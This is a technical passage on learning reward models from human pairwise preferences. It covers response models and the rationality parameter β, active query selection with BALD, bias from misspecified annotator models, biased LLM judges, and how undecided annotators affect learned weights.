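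To find out whether people's preferences follow regret or summed reward, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On held-out answers, the regret model had an average loss (the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual answer) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answer. The regret model was therefore better, but neither model predicted people very well.

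The effect on the learned behaviour depended on how much data there was and which pairs it included. With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both models produced near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. But the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch, that model learned to drive worse than a vehicle moving at random.

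People's answers also depend on how the question is presented. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved answers towards a chosen model, either regret or summed reward, by displaying its quantities on screen, by training people to use it, and to a lesser extent by rewording the question. But when participants had to apply their training to a new task, they followed neither model. R* therefore depends partly on the interface, and an estimate of it may not hold after a redesign. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between regret and summed reward mostly disappears for language models, where annotators usually compare single replies.

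### Learning β along with the reward

A learner that doesn't know β can keep a joint distribution over θ, β and, if needed, the lapse rate λ, and update that distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer.

Doubling β has the same effect on the annotator's answers as doubling every reward, so the learner can't tell the two apart, however much data it collects. Whatever the posterior implies about how to divide the effect between β and the scale of the rewards comes entirely from the prior. The designer therefore has to fix one of the two. Houlsby and colleagues fix the size of the noise, and Knox and colleagues leave out the noise parameter for the same reason. Alternatively, the designer can fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and let β vary.

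Differences between annotators are easier to learn. If all annotators share the same θ, the learner can infer the ratios between their β values from their answers, because the common scale cancels out. The designer then has to set only one annotator's β by convention.

Lapses change the shape of the response curve, so the learner can in principle infer λ too, but only from answers at several different margins. At βΔ = 2.4, the margin BALD scores highest, an annotator who never lapses picks the better option 91.7% of the time, and so does one who lapses 10% of the time and has βΔ = 3.26 on the same pair. Doubling the feature difference separates them, since the first would then pick the better option 99.2% of the time and the second 94.9%. If the annotator really does lapse, it takes about 90 answers at the larger difference to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the model with lapses, and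 a learner that gives more weight to the lapse-free model will rarely choose such comparisons.

#### Fitted against default β

Ghosal and colleagues avoid the scale problem by telling people which reward to pursue. β is then the only unknown, and they choose the value that makes the person's feedback most probable. In simulations, five pieces of feedback on each of four such rewards were enough for the fitted β to work about as well as the true one. The fitted β did much better than the default of β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy.

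They also simulated people with systematic biases that no value of β describes correctly. With demonstrations, fitting β still helped when the person was short-sighted or cared too much about the extremes of an experience, but not when the person was over-optimistic about what would happen next. When the optimism was strong, no reward function combined with a fitted β came close to reproducing the behaviour.

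They then tried the method on seven people, who gave comparisons and also demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, and it helped a great deal when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. On comparisons alone it was no worse than the default, since people answered almost perfectly. The study is small and its best result comes from steering the robot away from bad demonstrations, so it gives little evidence about a learner that uses only comparisons.

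This kind of calibration detects large errors in β but misses small ones. If the true β is 1, twenty comparisons at the most informative margin give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.34, which is enough to rule out β = 10, the value that was so harmful in the earlier examples. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 230 comparisons. Another concern is that people may be more or less careful when following someone else's reward than when judging by their own taste.

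### A score that ignores the annotator's parameters

Once β is an unknown, the ordinary BALD score gives credit for learning about it. That can waste queries, because what the developer wants is θ. Write ν for the nuisance parameters, such as β, λ or each annotator's reliability, and p for the probability that the annotator picks the first option given θ and ν. Houlsby and colleagues' score for this case, which came up earlier, is

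score(q) = h( E_θ,ν [p] ) − E_θ h( E_ν|θ [p] )

The new score differs from ordinary BALD only in the second term, where the learner averages p over the plausible values of ν before taking the entropy. Uncertainty about the annotator therefore counts as noise. The information an answer gives about θ and ν together equals the information it gives about θ plus the information it would give about ν if θ were known. The new score keeps only the information about θ.

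Take the two equally likely hypotheses again (only accuracy counts, or only brevity counts), and suppose that β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. The third query below compares a reply with one that is worse by 3 on both features.

| Query | Feature difference | Score for weights and β | Score for weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| B | (4, 0) | 0.190 | 0.073 |
| Better on both | (3, 3) | 0.245 | 0.000 |

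Ordinary BALD chooses the third question, which is in effect an attention check. Both hypotheses predict the same answer, so it reveals only whether the annotator is reliable. The nuisance version chooses B.

Sometimes the attention check would be the better choice. A learner that knows β can judge how much to trust every later answer, but a score computed only one query ahead includes almost none of that benefit. If the annotator picks the first reply in B, β and θ become dependent in the posterior, and the third query's score rises from zero to just 0.003 bits. A designer who wants early calibration questions will probably have to schedule them by hand. The designer also chooses what counts as a nuisance. Houlsby and colleagues mention cases in which the model's settings are the quantity of interest and the reward function is the nuisance.

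### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ in reliability, the learner can score each combination of query and annotator. Suppose one annotator has β = 1 and another has β = 3. In the earlier table of scores, the best query for the first is B, at 0.260 bits, and the best for the second is A, at 0.315 bits. The best query depends on who will answer it, so the learner can't choose the query before the annotator. If the more reliable annotator charges twice as much, asking the cheaper one B gives more information for the money.

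Liu and colleagues review several methods that model annotators' reliability. Most give each annotator one fixed reliability parameter, β, though the same person may be reliable on cookery and unreliable on contract law. A more recent method lets reliability vary with the type of conversation, and chooses the conversation and annotator together using the determinant of the Fisher information. Another predicts reliability from people's backgrounds. This looks unpromising, at least for judgments of harm, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

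The bigger danger is confusing unusual values with unreliability. Suppose most annotators care about accuracy and one cares only about brevity. When the trade-off between the two is large, that person picks the briefer reply 98% of the time. A model with a shared reward and a separate β for each annotator can't represent this. Its best fit sets the person's β to zero, the lowest value allowed, which treats someone with very consistent preferences as a source of random answers. A learner that chooses its annotators will then stop asking this person and never collect the answers that might have corrected the mistake.

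Models that give each person or group its own reward avoid this, but they need more answers from each person. They also require a decision about what to learn, which is easy to overlook when fitting a single reward. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or some robust compromise, and no score for choosing queries can settle that.

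### Checks that can reveal a wrong response model

#### Random held-out comparisons

The basic check is to set aside part of the annotation budget for a random sample of the comparisons the reward model will be used on, and never train on them. The developer should then look at the probabilities the model gave to the annotators' answers, not just how often it picked the option they preferred.

Wu's experiments show why it isn't enough to check which option a reward model ranks higher. Wu swapped the labels on a growing share of the training data for two reward models. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. But its average reward margin had halved with 16% swapped. As long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the same option tends to stay ahead, so accuracy changes little while the margins shrink.

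Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal a bias that the training and test answers share. If annotators prefer long replies for no good reason, a reward model that has learned to score long replies higher will pass. When a model fails, the result doesn't show whether the cause is the response model, the reward features or a shortage of data.

#### Repeated queries

Asking the same person the same question again some days later, with the options swapped, measures their noise without a reward model. It also shows how accurately any model could predict their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences. If the two answers are independent, the best possible predictor of a single answer would be right between 74% and 85% of the time. The paper's reward model reached 72.8% on strong preferences, so it might be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage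 points below the best possible accuracy.

The range is that wide because one repetition can't show how the noise is distributed across pairs. Every pair may be somewhat noisy, or half may be answered at random and the rest with certainty. BALD would choose very different queries in those two cases, so it helps to repeat pairs with both large and small predicted margins. People may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more reliable than they are. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, no consistency check will reveal an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

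#### Calibration by predicted margin

The third check groups the held-out comparisons by predicted margin and compares the predicted and actual shares of answers in each group. If the assumed β is too high, the predictions are too extreme everywhere, unless the weights have shrunk to compensate. Lapses make the curve of actual shares level off below 100% as the margin grows. A mixture of people with different values also flattens the curve, and may be hard to tell apart from lapses or a β that is too high.

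This check can fail where the predicted margin is zero. Suppose a group contains many pairs like the two driving clips, and in each pair people choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time. If that clip appears first in half of the pairs, the first option wins about half the time, as the model predicts. Repeating the queries would quickly expose the problem, because people would keep giving the same answer to each question, while the model predicts even odds.

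#### Why the test questions should be random

These checks can miss errors if they are run on the answers BALD has already collected, although reusing those answers would save money. In the earlier example with 10% lapses, the learner ended up choosing exactly those queries where its predictions were right. A thousand such answers would have made the model look perfect, even though the learned weight was a quarter too low.

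A good model can also look inaccurate on the queries BALD chooses. BALD avoids questions with predictable answers, so even a learner that knows the true θ and β will mispredict about one answer in twelve at the margin BALD tends to choose, and far more on close pairs. The same model might be wrong much less often on a random sample of queries.

With 100 held-out comparisons at a difference of 3, the learner in the lapse example would predict about one upset, but about five would occur. Flagging the annotator model whenever there are four or more upsets would catch the problem about three times in four and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. A random sample would spread the 100 comparisons over many differences, so the developer would need several times as many comparisons to be equally sure.

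## When does choosing queries do worse than asking at random?

A wrong response model also misleads a learner that asks random queries. In the lapse example, where the true weight is 2, BALD settles on 1.47, but a learner that asks about differences of 1 and 3 equally often settles on 1.19. To find out whether choosing queries increases the error, researchers have to fit the same wrong model to data from chosen queries and to data from random ones. Most of these comparisons use simulated annotators, whose true preferences are known.

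### Choices between gambles

The clearest loss for active learning comes from Sloman and colleagues, who simulated people deciding whether to accept a gamble. Each gamble pays a gain G with probability p and otherwise costs an amount L, while refusing it changes nothing. The learner assumes expected utility theory, under which the margin between accepting and refusing is

Δ = p G^α − (1 − p) L^α

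The only unknown is α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly extra money loses its value. The Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 converts the margin into the probability of each answer. In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner chose 100 queries from a set of 200 random gambles, either by information gain or at random. The researchers tracked how well it predicted the answers to all 200.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, the error fell faster with chosen queries than with random ones, and both methods ended close to the lowest possible error. The researchers then simulated people who follow cumulative prospect theory, which better describes real decisions about risk. Under this theory, people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, here by a factor between 1 and 2. The learner still assumed expected utility theory, and it ended with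 a higher error from chosen queries than from random ones.

A small example shows why the choice of gambles matters. Suppose a person has α = 0.5, weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains and does not distort probabilities. All three gambles below have even odds.

| Gamble | How often the person accepts | α that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Win 20 or lose 10 | 47% | 0 |
| Win 10 or lose 10 | 31% | any (the model always predicts 50%) |
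| Win 10 or lose 20 | 15% | 0.73 |

The learner has no parameter for loss aversion, so the effect of loss aversion goes into its estimate of α, which then depends on the mix of gambles. BALD never asks about the middle gamble, because that gamble's margin is zero under every α. Random queries would include it, and although the answers would not change the estimate of α, a developer could see from them that the model is wrong.

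Sloman and colleagues measure misspecification as the KL divergence between the real answers and the predictions of the best-fitting model, averaged over the queries the model will be used on. Their measure of active learning bias is

bias = (expected loss after active learning) / (expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

where the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the actual answer.

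In the lapse example, if the model will be used equally on differences of 1 and 3, the misspecification is 0.013 nats. The best-fitting weight of 1.19 has an average loss of 0.333 and BALD's weight of 1.47 has a loss of 0.340, so the bias is 2%. Random queries from the same mix have no bias in the long run. BALD's estimate is closer to the true weight of 2, but it has a higher loss because the loss also includes how well the model predicts lapses.

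After a limited number of queries, the bias measure also includes ordinary error from having too little data, which affects random queries too. The gap between BALD and random querying is therefore better evidence than the bias measure alone. In the gamble simulations, larger misspecification generally came with larger bias, though the relationship was less consistent than in the researchers' linear regressions.

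### Does assuming more noise help?

In one of those regressions, the learner fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve and assumed noise with a standard deviation of 100. Chosen points led to worse predictions than random ones. When the learner instead assumed a standard deviation of 1,000, the two methods ended with almost the same error.

Assuming more noise changes both which points the learner selects and what it concludes from them, and either change could help. To separate the two effects, Sloman and colleagues kept the points selected under the original assumption and changed only the noise used in the update. The bias fell by nearly as much as when both changed, so almost all of the improvement came from the update.

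Part of that improvement comes from how they measured the loss. The loss from an error in the fitted line grows with the square of the error divided by twice the assumed variance, so assuming a standard deviation ten times larger makes the same error add a hundredth as much to the loss. If the prior is weak, the same points also produce almost the same line whatever noise the learner assumes. The learner's predictions became less confident, which is useful, but its estimate of the curve probably improved very little.

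These regressions also show that a wrong model can cause bias even when it doesn't affect which points are selected. The selected points were the same whatever the true curve was, yet the bias still grew as the model became more misspecified. The researchers saw the same pattern when they restricted the sample in other ways, so the problem comes from unrepresentative data in general.

It is less clear how far the separation test applies to comparisons, where both the assumed β and the earlier answers affect the choice of query. In the gamble simulations, assuming β = 0.1 when the true value was 1 reduced the bias, but Sloman and colleagues didn't repeat the separation test. In their simpler problem with yes-or-no outcomes and a logistic curve, assuming more noise also reduced the bias, but chosen queries remained worse than random ones at all three noise levels.

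In the earlier example with accuracy and brevity, correcting only the update still left the learner choosing the less informative query, which suggests that both the update and the choice of query matter for comparisons.

### Moral preferences

Keswani and colleagues tested a wider range of departures from the model, using simulated people who answer moral questions such as which patient should get a kidney. Each option had 3 to 15 features, and each person answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers measured how many of 1,000 new answers the learner predicted correctly and averaged the results over 50 people per condition.

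BALD chose each query from 1,000 random candidates using the Gaussian process formula of Houlsby and colleagues, but the answers were used to train a separate linear classifier that doesn't use the assumed answer probabilities. The experiments therefore mainly test query selection and can't show the harm an overconfident Bayesian update does.

When people had stable linear preferences and made no errors, BALD beat random queries in every setting. The other conditions gave mixed results:

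| What the simulated person does | BALD compared with random queries |
|---|---|
| Makes errors mainly on close pairs | Ahead, even with a lot of noise |
| Draws new weights for each question | About equal at almost every noise level |
| Follows simple if–then rules | Slightly ahead with many features, equal or behind with few |
| Lets features affect each other's importance | Ahead when there are few such interactions |
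| Uses features the learner cannot see | Ahead, but by less as more features are hidden |
| Changes preferences partway through | Recovers with 5 features, but can stay equal or behind with 10 |

The first condition is easy for BALD. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the margin, which matches the probit model BALD assumes, except possibly in scale. With a noise level of 2, BALD was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. A rule that picks the pair closest to a predicted tie lost its lead as the noise grew, as one would expect.

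Hidden features probably do limited harm for a similar reason. If they vary independently of the visible ones, they push some answers one way and some the other, much like ordinary noise. A hidden feature that usually accompanies a visible one would do more harm, because the learner would attribute its effect to the visible feature.

BALD did worst when people changed their minds partway through. In one test, a person who had weighed up every feature started using only the most important one. With five features and a change after 10 comparisons, BALD overtook random queries within another 10 comparisons on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30, it did no better than random queries, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons. Answers from before the change mislead the learner under either method, but BALD also uses them to choose the next query. Smaller changes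 were much less of a problem. When people kept using their four most important features, BALD recovered well and stayed ahead of random queries.

When a person's decisions didn't fit the model, BALD mostly tied with random queries in these results, instead of losing to them as it did in those of Sloman and colleagues. One reason may be that Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, while Sloman and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities. Wu's label-swapping experiments showed that a reward model can keep picking the right option while its margins become badly wrong, which a count of correct predictions would miss.

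### Judges whose errors no longer cancel

Language models that stand in for human annotators have their own biases. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets a few answers from humans and many from a language-model judge. It shows that selecting queries can make errors harmful that would have done no harm in an ordinary sample.

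The judge's error on a query is its probability of choosing the first reply minus the human probability. If these errors, each multiplied by the query's feature difference, average to zero over the queries asked, the learner fits the right weight even though the judge may be wrong on every query. Selecting queries changes how often each one appears, so the average may no longer be zero.

In one of their examples there is a single feature, and people don't care about it, so its true weight is 0. The queries have feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. The judge picks the first reply 60% of the time on all of them, while people pick it 50% of the time. In an ordinary sample these queries make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the total, and the judge's errors cancel:

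0.1 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 1) = 0

If the learner asks the three queries equally often, the average is 0.13 and the fitted weight is 0.12. If it asks only the first, which is the most informative when the weight is near zero, the fitted weight is 0.14. Checking the judge against human answers in an ordinary sample might not reveal the problem.

This judge favours whichever reply comes first, so showing the replies in random order would cancel the error for any mix of queries. But random order doesn't help with a judge that favours long replies, because the longer reply is still longer in either position.

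#### The correction

Du and colleagues model the judge's bias explicitly. The judge's log-odds are the human margin plus a second weighted sum, whose weights a describe the bias. Their method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), chooses queries for the information they give about the human parameters θ once the learner has also had to estimate a. In terms of Fisher information, this is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

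where A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. The idea is the same as in the version of BALD that treats the annotator's parameters as a nuisance. NAOD also gives more weight to errors in θ that would change which replies a language model trained on the reward would produce.

In the three-query example, a learner that asks only about a feature difference of 3 can't distinguish a judge who likes the feature from one who likes the first reply, because both would give the same answers. It needs queries with different feature differences to separate them, so NAOD divides most of its judge answers between differences of 3 and −1. A rule that ignores this overlap puts about 90% of its answers on the difference of 3, the most the experiment allowed.

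Du and colleagues simulated this with equal numbers of human and judge answers. The loss, scaled by the sample size, was about 0.43 for NAOD, 0.53 for random queries and 1.14 for the rule that ignored the overlap. All three learners used the correct model of the judge in their updates, so the choice of queries alone can make an information-seeking rule's loss more than twice that of random queries. Sloman and colleagues found the reverse in linear regression.

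Leaving the bias out of the update was far more harmful. In a version with two features and 3,840 judge answers, the scaled loss was 27.6 without the bias term and 0.70 with it. The learner without the term predicted a loss of only 0.39, so the error was not visible in its own estimate.

#### Results on real comparisons

The researchers then used an archive of 49,635 usable comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The archive included answers from humans and from 17 language-model judges. The learner received 32 to 512 human answers and chose 256 to 1,024 queries for a judge to answer. The loss below measures how far the learned reward would lead a language model away from replies that score well under a reference reward, which the researchers had fitted to a separate set of human answers.

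| How the learner chose queries for the judge | Loss (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Information about θ, ignoring overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Determinant of the Fisher information | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than collecting no new answers. The determinant rule, a close relative of BALD, had half the loss of random queries even though it ignored the judge's bias when choosing queries. However, every learner accounted for the bias in its update, which helped the determinant rule. NAOD's loss was 19% lower than the determinant rule's, but that advantage disappeared with the largest budgets.

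The learners differed much less in how often they predicted the human choice. NAOD's lead over random queries was 0.05 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing queries well improved the size of the margins but hardly changed which reply scored higher.

The correction also needs a lot of data of its own. The researchers learned the form of each judge's bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge answers, which they didn't count in the budget. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers, NAOD did worse than the rule that ignores the overlap when NAOD learned the bias from 240 or 480 earlier pairs of answers, matched it at 960 pairs, and did better at 1,920. A developer with only a few hundred human answers might therefore do better with the simpler rule.

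NAOD had a lower loss than that rule for 15 of the 17 judges. It gained most on the base version of Llama 3 8B, one of the judges whose bias was hardest to separate from human preferences. All the judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models.

### Speed against lasting bias

Choosing queries can make learning faster, but it can also add a bias if the model of the annotator is wrong. The speed advantage shrinks as answers accumulate, because random queries eventually provide enough data too, while the bias remains.

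A rough calculation shows when random queries take over. After n random answers, a model with k parameters typically has an excess loss of about k/(2n) nats per prediction, compared with its best-fitting version. Suppose chosen queries are s times as efficient but add a lasting loss of b. Random queries then become better after about

n = k (1 − 1/s) / (2b)

answers. In the lapse example, b is about 0.007 nats. If choosing queries made learning twice as fast, random queries would overtake after about 37 answers with one unknown weight, and after about 370 with ten. The formula is only accurate for large n, so the first figure is especially rough.

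This helps explain why the experiments got different results. The gamble learner had one unknown and asked 100 queries, enough for the bias to outweigh the gain in speed. Keswani and colleagues stopped at 50 comparisons, with up to 15 weights to learn. When their simulated people followed if–then rules, BALD did slightly better than random queries with many features but not with few, as the formula predicts. The mini-golf study, in which BALD beat random queries with real people, used only 15 questions per person.

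The size of b depends on the kind of error. When annotators are simply noisier than assumed, the learner can often compensate by shrinking all the weights, and the choice of queries matters little in the long run. But loss aversion and a judge's preference for long replies push the answers to particular queries in a consistent direction, so the fitted weights depend on the mix of queries. Occasional bad data can also mislead the selection. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, show a case where choosing measurements by information gain fails to find both of two hidden signal sources because the model doesn't allow for corrupted measurements.

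Unrepresentative queries are not always harmful. Tang and colleagues ran three prediction tasks with a wrong model, and in two of them the selection rule with the least representative queries was also the most accurate.

BALD can also do worse than random queries for reasons unrelated to the annotator. In the robot simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing queries by mutual information took fewer queries than choosing at random when the reward had few dimensions, but more at the highest number of dimensions tested. Noise in the answers increased the relative advantage of active querying. Poor performance relative to random queries is therefore not enough to show that the response model is wrong, and a developer would need to check the model directly.

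## What happens when annotators must choose but cannot decide?

The simulated annotators so far always had an answer to give. Real people sometimes don't, but a comparison with only two possible answers makes them give one anyway. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. The second, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin.

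The second group chose the coin in 30% of its answers. The group that had to pick a patient gave the more popular one 83% of its votes. In the second group, that patient's share is 89% if the coin flips are dropped, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Half votes would be correct if people chose the coin only when they had no preference, since they would then split evenly when forced to pick. The researchers could statistically reject both ways of treating the flips. If the two groups held similar views, the people who would have flipped a coin chose the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to decide.

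On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a pair of this kind, in which the patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when forced to choose, though most would rather leave it to chance. A learner that pools the forced answers and assumes Bradley–Terry with β = 1 would treat a 90% majority as a clear preference, with a margin of 2.2.

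### Indifference and conflict

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si propose a response model with two undecided states. Bradley–Terry subtracts the evidence for one option from the evidence for the other and keeps only the difference. Flanigan and Si also keep the total. In their simulations each option has features between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The model then uses two quantities:

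- The total evidence, T, adds up the sizes of all the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight.
- The margin, Δ, adds up the same weighted differences with their signs, so that opposing ones cancel.

A person is indifferent when T is below a threshold τ_ind, because nothing they care about differs much between the options. They are conflicted when T is at least τ_ind but the size of Δ is less than τ_con × T, because strong reasons on each side nearly cancel. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley. A person is indifferent about whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers.

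The table shows the model applied to a person who gives accuracy and brevity a weight of 0.5 each, with both thresholds at 0.25 and β = 10.

| Feature difference | Total evidence | Margin | First chosen under Bradley–Terry | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62% | Indifferent |
| (0.9, −0.8) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 62% | Conflicted |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 88% | Indifferent |
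| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 95% | Prefers the first |

Bradley–Terry cannot distinguish the first two rows. BALD, however, is likely to score the second higher, because it tends to favour comparisons with large feature differences and a nearly even predicted answer, which are the ones that produce conflict.

### When people have to pick anyway

Flanigan and Si tested what happens when the learner assumes Bradley–Terry and undecided people must answer. The task was to choose one of five recipients, each described by five features. They simulated 40 people with random weights, usually concentrated on one or two features. In each round the learner drew 50 random pairs, scored them by BALD and asked about the highest-scoring pair. It stopped when its estimate had settled.

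Both thresholds were 0.25. At that threshold, someone who cares about a single feature is indifferent on 44% of random pairs. People who had a preference answered exactly as the learner assumed, with β = 10. Undecided people flipped a coin, followed the most important feature on which the options differed, or picked the option most like themselves.

The weights came out badly wrong in all three cases. The total error across the five weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. It was negligible when undecided people answered by Bradley–Terry too. The choices made with the learned weights were much better on average, but not in the worst case:

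| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss, over 300 random choices, is the value lost by choosing recipients with the learned weights, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst recipient. The worst-case loss is the largest possible loss on any single choice, as a share of the largest possible difference in value.

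The average holds up because a choice depends only on which option scores highest, and moderately wrong weights seldom change that. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the learner estimates 0.83 and 0.17. The two sets of weights rank a pair differently only if one option trails on the first feature by between 20% and 43% of its lead on the second. This is true of about 6% of random pairs, and in most of them the options differ little in true value. But the learner would also reject an option that leads by 1 on the second feature and trails by 0.21 on the first, although its true value is higher by 0.15.

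When people followed their top priority, the learner's estimate of the top weight was typically off by 0.13, and it was too high in 38 of 40 runs. With people who favoured options like themselves, the weights moved towards the person's own features in 35 of 40 runs. This second bias did the most damage to choices because it can push the weights well away from what the person values.

Coin flips pushed the weights in no consistent direction, but the weights were still wrong. Part of the reason may be that the learner could not account for the extra noise. It fixed β at 10 and required the weights to add up to 1, so it could not shrink them as the learner with a wrong β did earlier. In the third row of the first table, for example, its model gives the first option an 88% chance of being chosen, but an annotator flipping a coin picks it 50% of the time.

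The coin flip also fits the kidney survey worst of the three rules. In that survey, people who would have preferred to flip a coin leaned strongly one way when forced to choose. Following the top priority would produce that pattern when the patients differ in only one respect, but group totals can't show which rule any individual used.

Every learner in this test chose its queries with BALD. Without a random-query baseline, the results can't separate error caused by the choice of queries from error caused by updating on the answers with the wrong model. Random queries would also have produced some forced answers. BALD would have produced more if it does favour conflict, but the test doesn't measure this.

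### When people can say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si then let people say when they were indifferent or conflicted. One learner was given the thresholds and used all four answers (first, second, indifferent and conflicted). Another received the same answers but modeled people with Bradley–Terry and discarded the undecided answers, though each still counted as a query. A third learner, the benchmark, queried an ideal annotator who could answer only first or second and always followed Bradley–Terry, however hard the choice.

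| Learner | Weight error after 100 queries, thresholds 0.4 | Average loss after 25 queries, thresholds 0.4 | Average loss after 25 queries, thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choice | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Weight error runs from 0 to 2. With thresholds of 0.4, the learner that used undecided answers brought the error below 0.05 in about 25 queries, few enough for a real survey. The ideal annotator doesn't depend on the thresholds, so the difference between 1.2% and 0.8% is due to chance and gives a rough idea of how noisy these figures are.

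The learner with the ideal annotator did better only at the highest thresholds, where people are undecided about almost everything. This is surprising because its response model was exactly right.

A report of indifference reveals how much a person cares about the difference between two replies, while forced choice mostly reveals which reply is ahead. Suppose a person's weights for accuracy and brevity are equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.6, 0.4), and the first reply is better by 0.5 on accuracy and equal on brevity. Under forced choice with β = 10, the person picks the first reply 98.9% of the time with the first set of weights and 95.3% with the second. The answer is almost certain in both cases, so the question scores only 0.009 bits. If the person can report indifference and both thresholds are 0.4, the same question scores one bit. The total evidence is 0.45 under the first set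 of weights and 0.30 under the second, so the person reports indifference only with the second set, and the answer identifies the weights.

The full bit also depends on people never making a mistake about whether they are indifferent. This response model generously assumes they don't, and applies noise only to the choice between the first option, the second option and conflict. If people correctly report whether they are indifferent only 80% of the time, whichever set of weights they have, the question is worth 0.28 bits, provided the learner knows the error rate. That is still about 30 times as much as under forced choice.

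Someone may answer "indifferent" to avoid thinking, even when that answer has zero probability under their true weights. A learner that doesn't account for this will rule those weights out, and no later answer can bring them back. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse the option to save effort, but they didn't simulate this.

A single "can't decide" answer would be safer. In another version, people reported only that they were undecided, without saying which kind, and the learner did almost as well. With this single answer, the question in the example above still scores 0.83 bits. The learner can attribute an unexpected "can't decide" to conflict, so a lazy answer no longer eliminates the true weights. A firm choice from someone who is indifferent would still eliminate them.

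The thresholds in the table are also high. At a threshold of 0.4, a person who cares about a single feature is indifferent on 64% of random pairs, and at 0.6 on 84%. People in the kidney survey chose the coin in 30% of their answers, though the researchers had picked those questions in advance. The advantage in average loss grew as people were undecided more often, so it would probably be smaller for people like those in the survey.

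#### Which questions BALD asks

The learners also received very different answers. As the indifference threshold rose, the learner that discarded undecided answers soon used most of its queries on pairs that left people indifferent, and as the conflict threshold rose, it used most of them on pairs that left people conflicted. Its response model has no undecided answers, so BALD cannot account for them when choosing a query. Discarding an undecided answer leaves the posterior unchanged, so BALD chooses the same kind of query in the next round.

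The learners that used undecided answers got a mix of decided and undecided answers at most threshold settings, so they were neither avoiding difficult comparisons nor asking only those. Flanigan and Si caution that the benefit may be smaller with random queries, because undecided answers might then come less often or on less informative pairs.

#### Why discarding answers biases the weights

Collecting more answers would not correct the bias in a learner that discards reports of conflict. If both thresholds are raised to 0.4 for the person with equal weights and the pair with a feature difference of (0.9, −0.3), the person picks the first option 64.6% of the time and the second 0.4% of the time, and reports conflict otherwise. Among the decided answers, the first option wins 99.3% of the time. Bradley–Terry would give it 95.3% at the true margin of 0.3, so the learner infers a margin of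 0.5 and has to give accuracy a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.5 to fit it.

Discarding reports of indifference removes the pairs with the least total evidence, and the learner sometimes needs those pairs to tell one set of weights from another.

Votes on chatbots show a similar distortion. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties in Chatbot Arena and found that the median share of ties was 21% among pairs of models close in quality. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side shrank the smaller margins, so dropping ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are.

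### When the learner doesn't know the thresholds or the noise

A developer won't know an annotator's thresholds in advance, so in one variant the learner inferred both along with the weights. It allowed any value from 0 to 1 for the indifference threshold and considered ten values for the conflict threshold, none of which exactly matched the true ones. This learner was almost as fast as the one that knew the thresholds. It used the ordinary BALD score, which also rewards learning about the thresholds, but this evidently wasted few queries.

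At an indifference threshold of 0.8, it was even slightly ahead at the start. Flanigan and Si suggest that its uncertainty about the thresholds stopped it from reacting too strongly to noisy answers.

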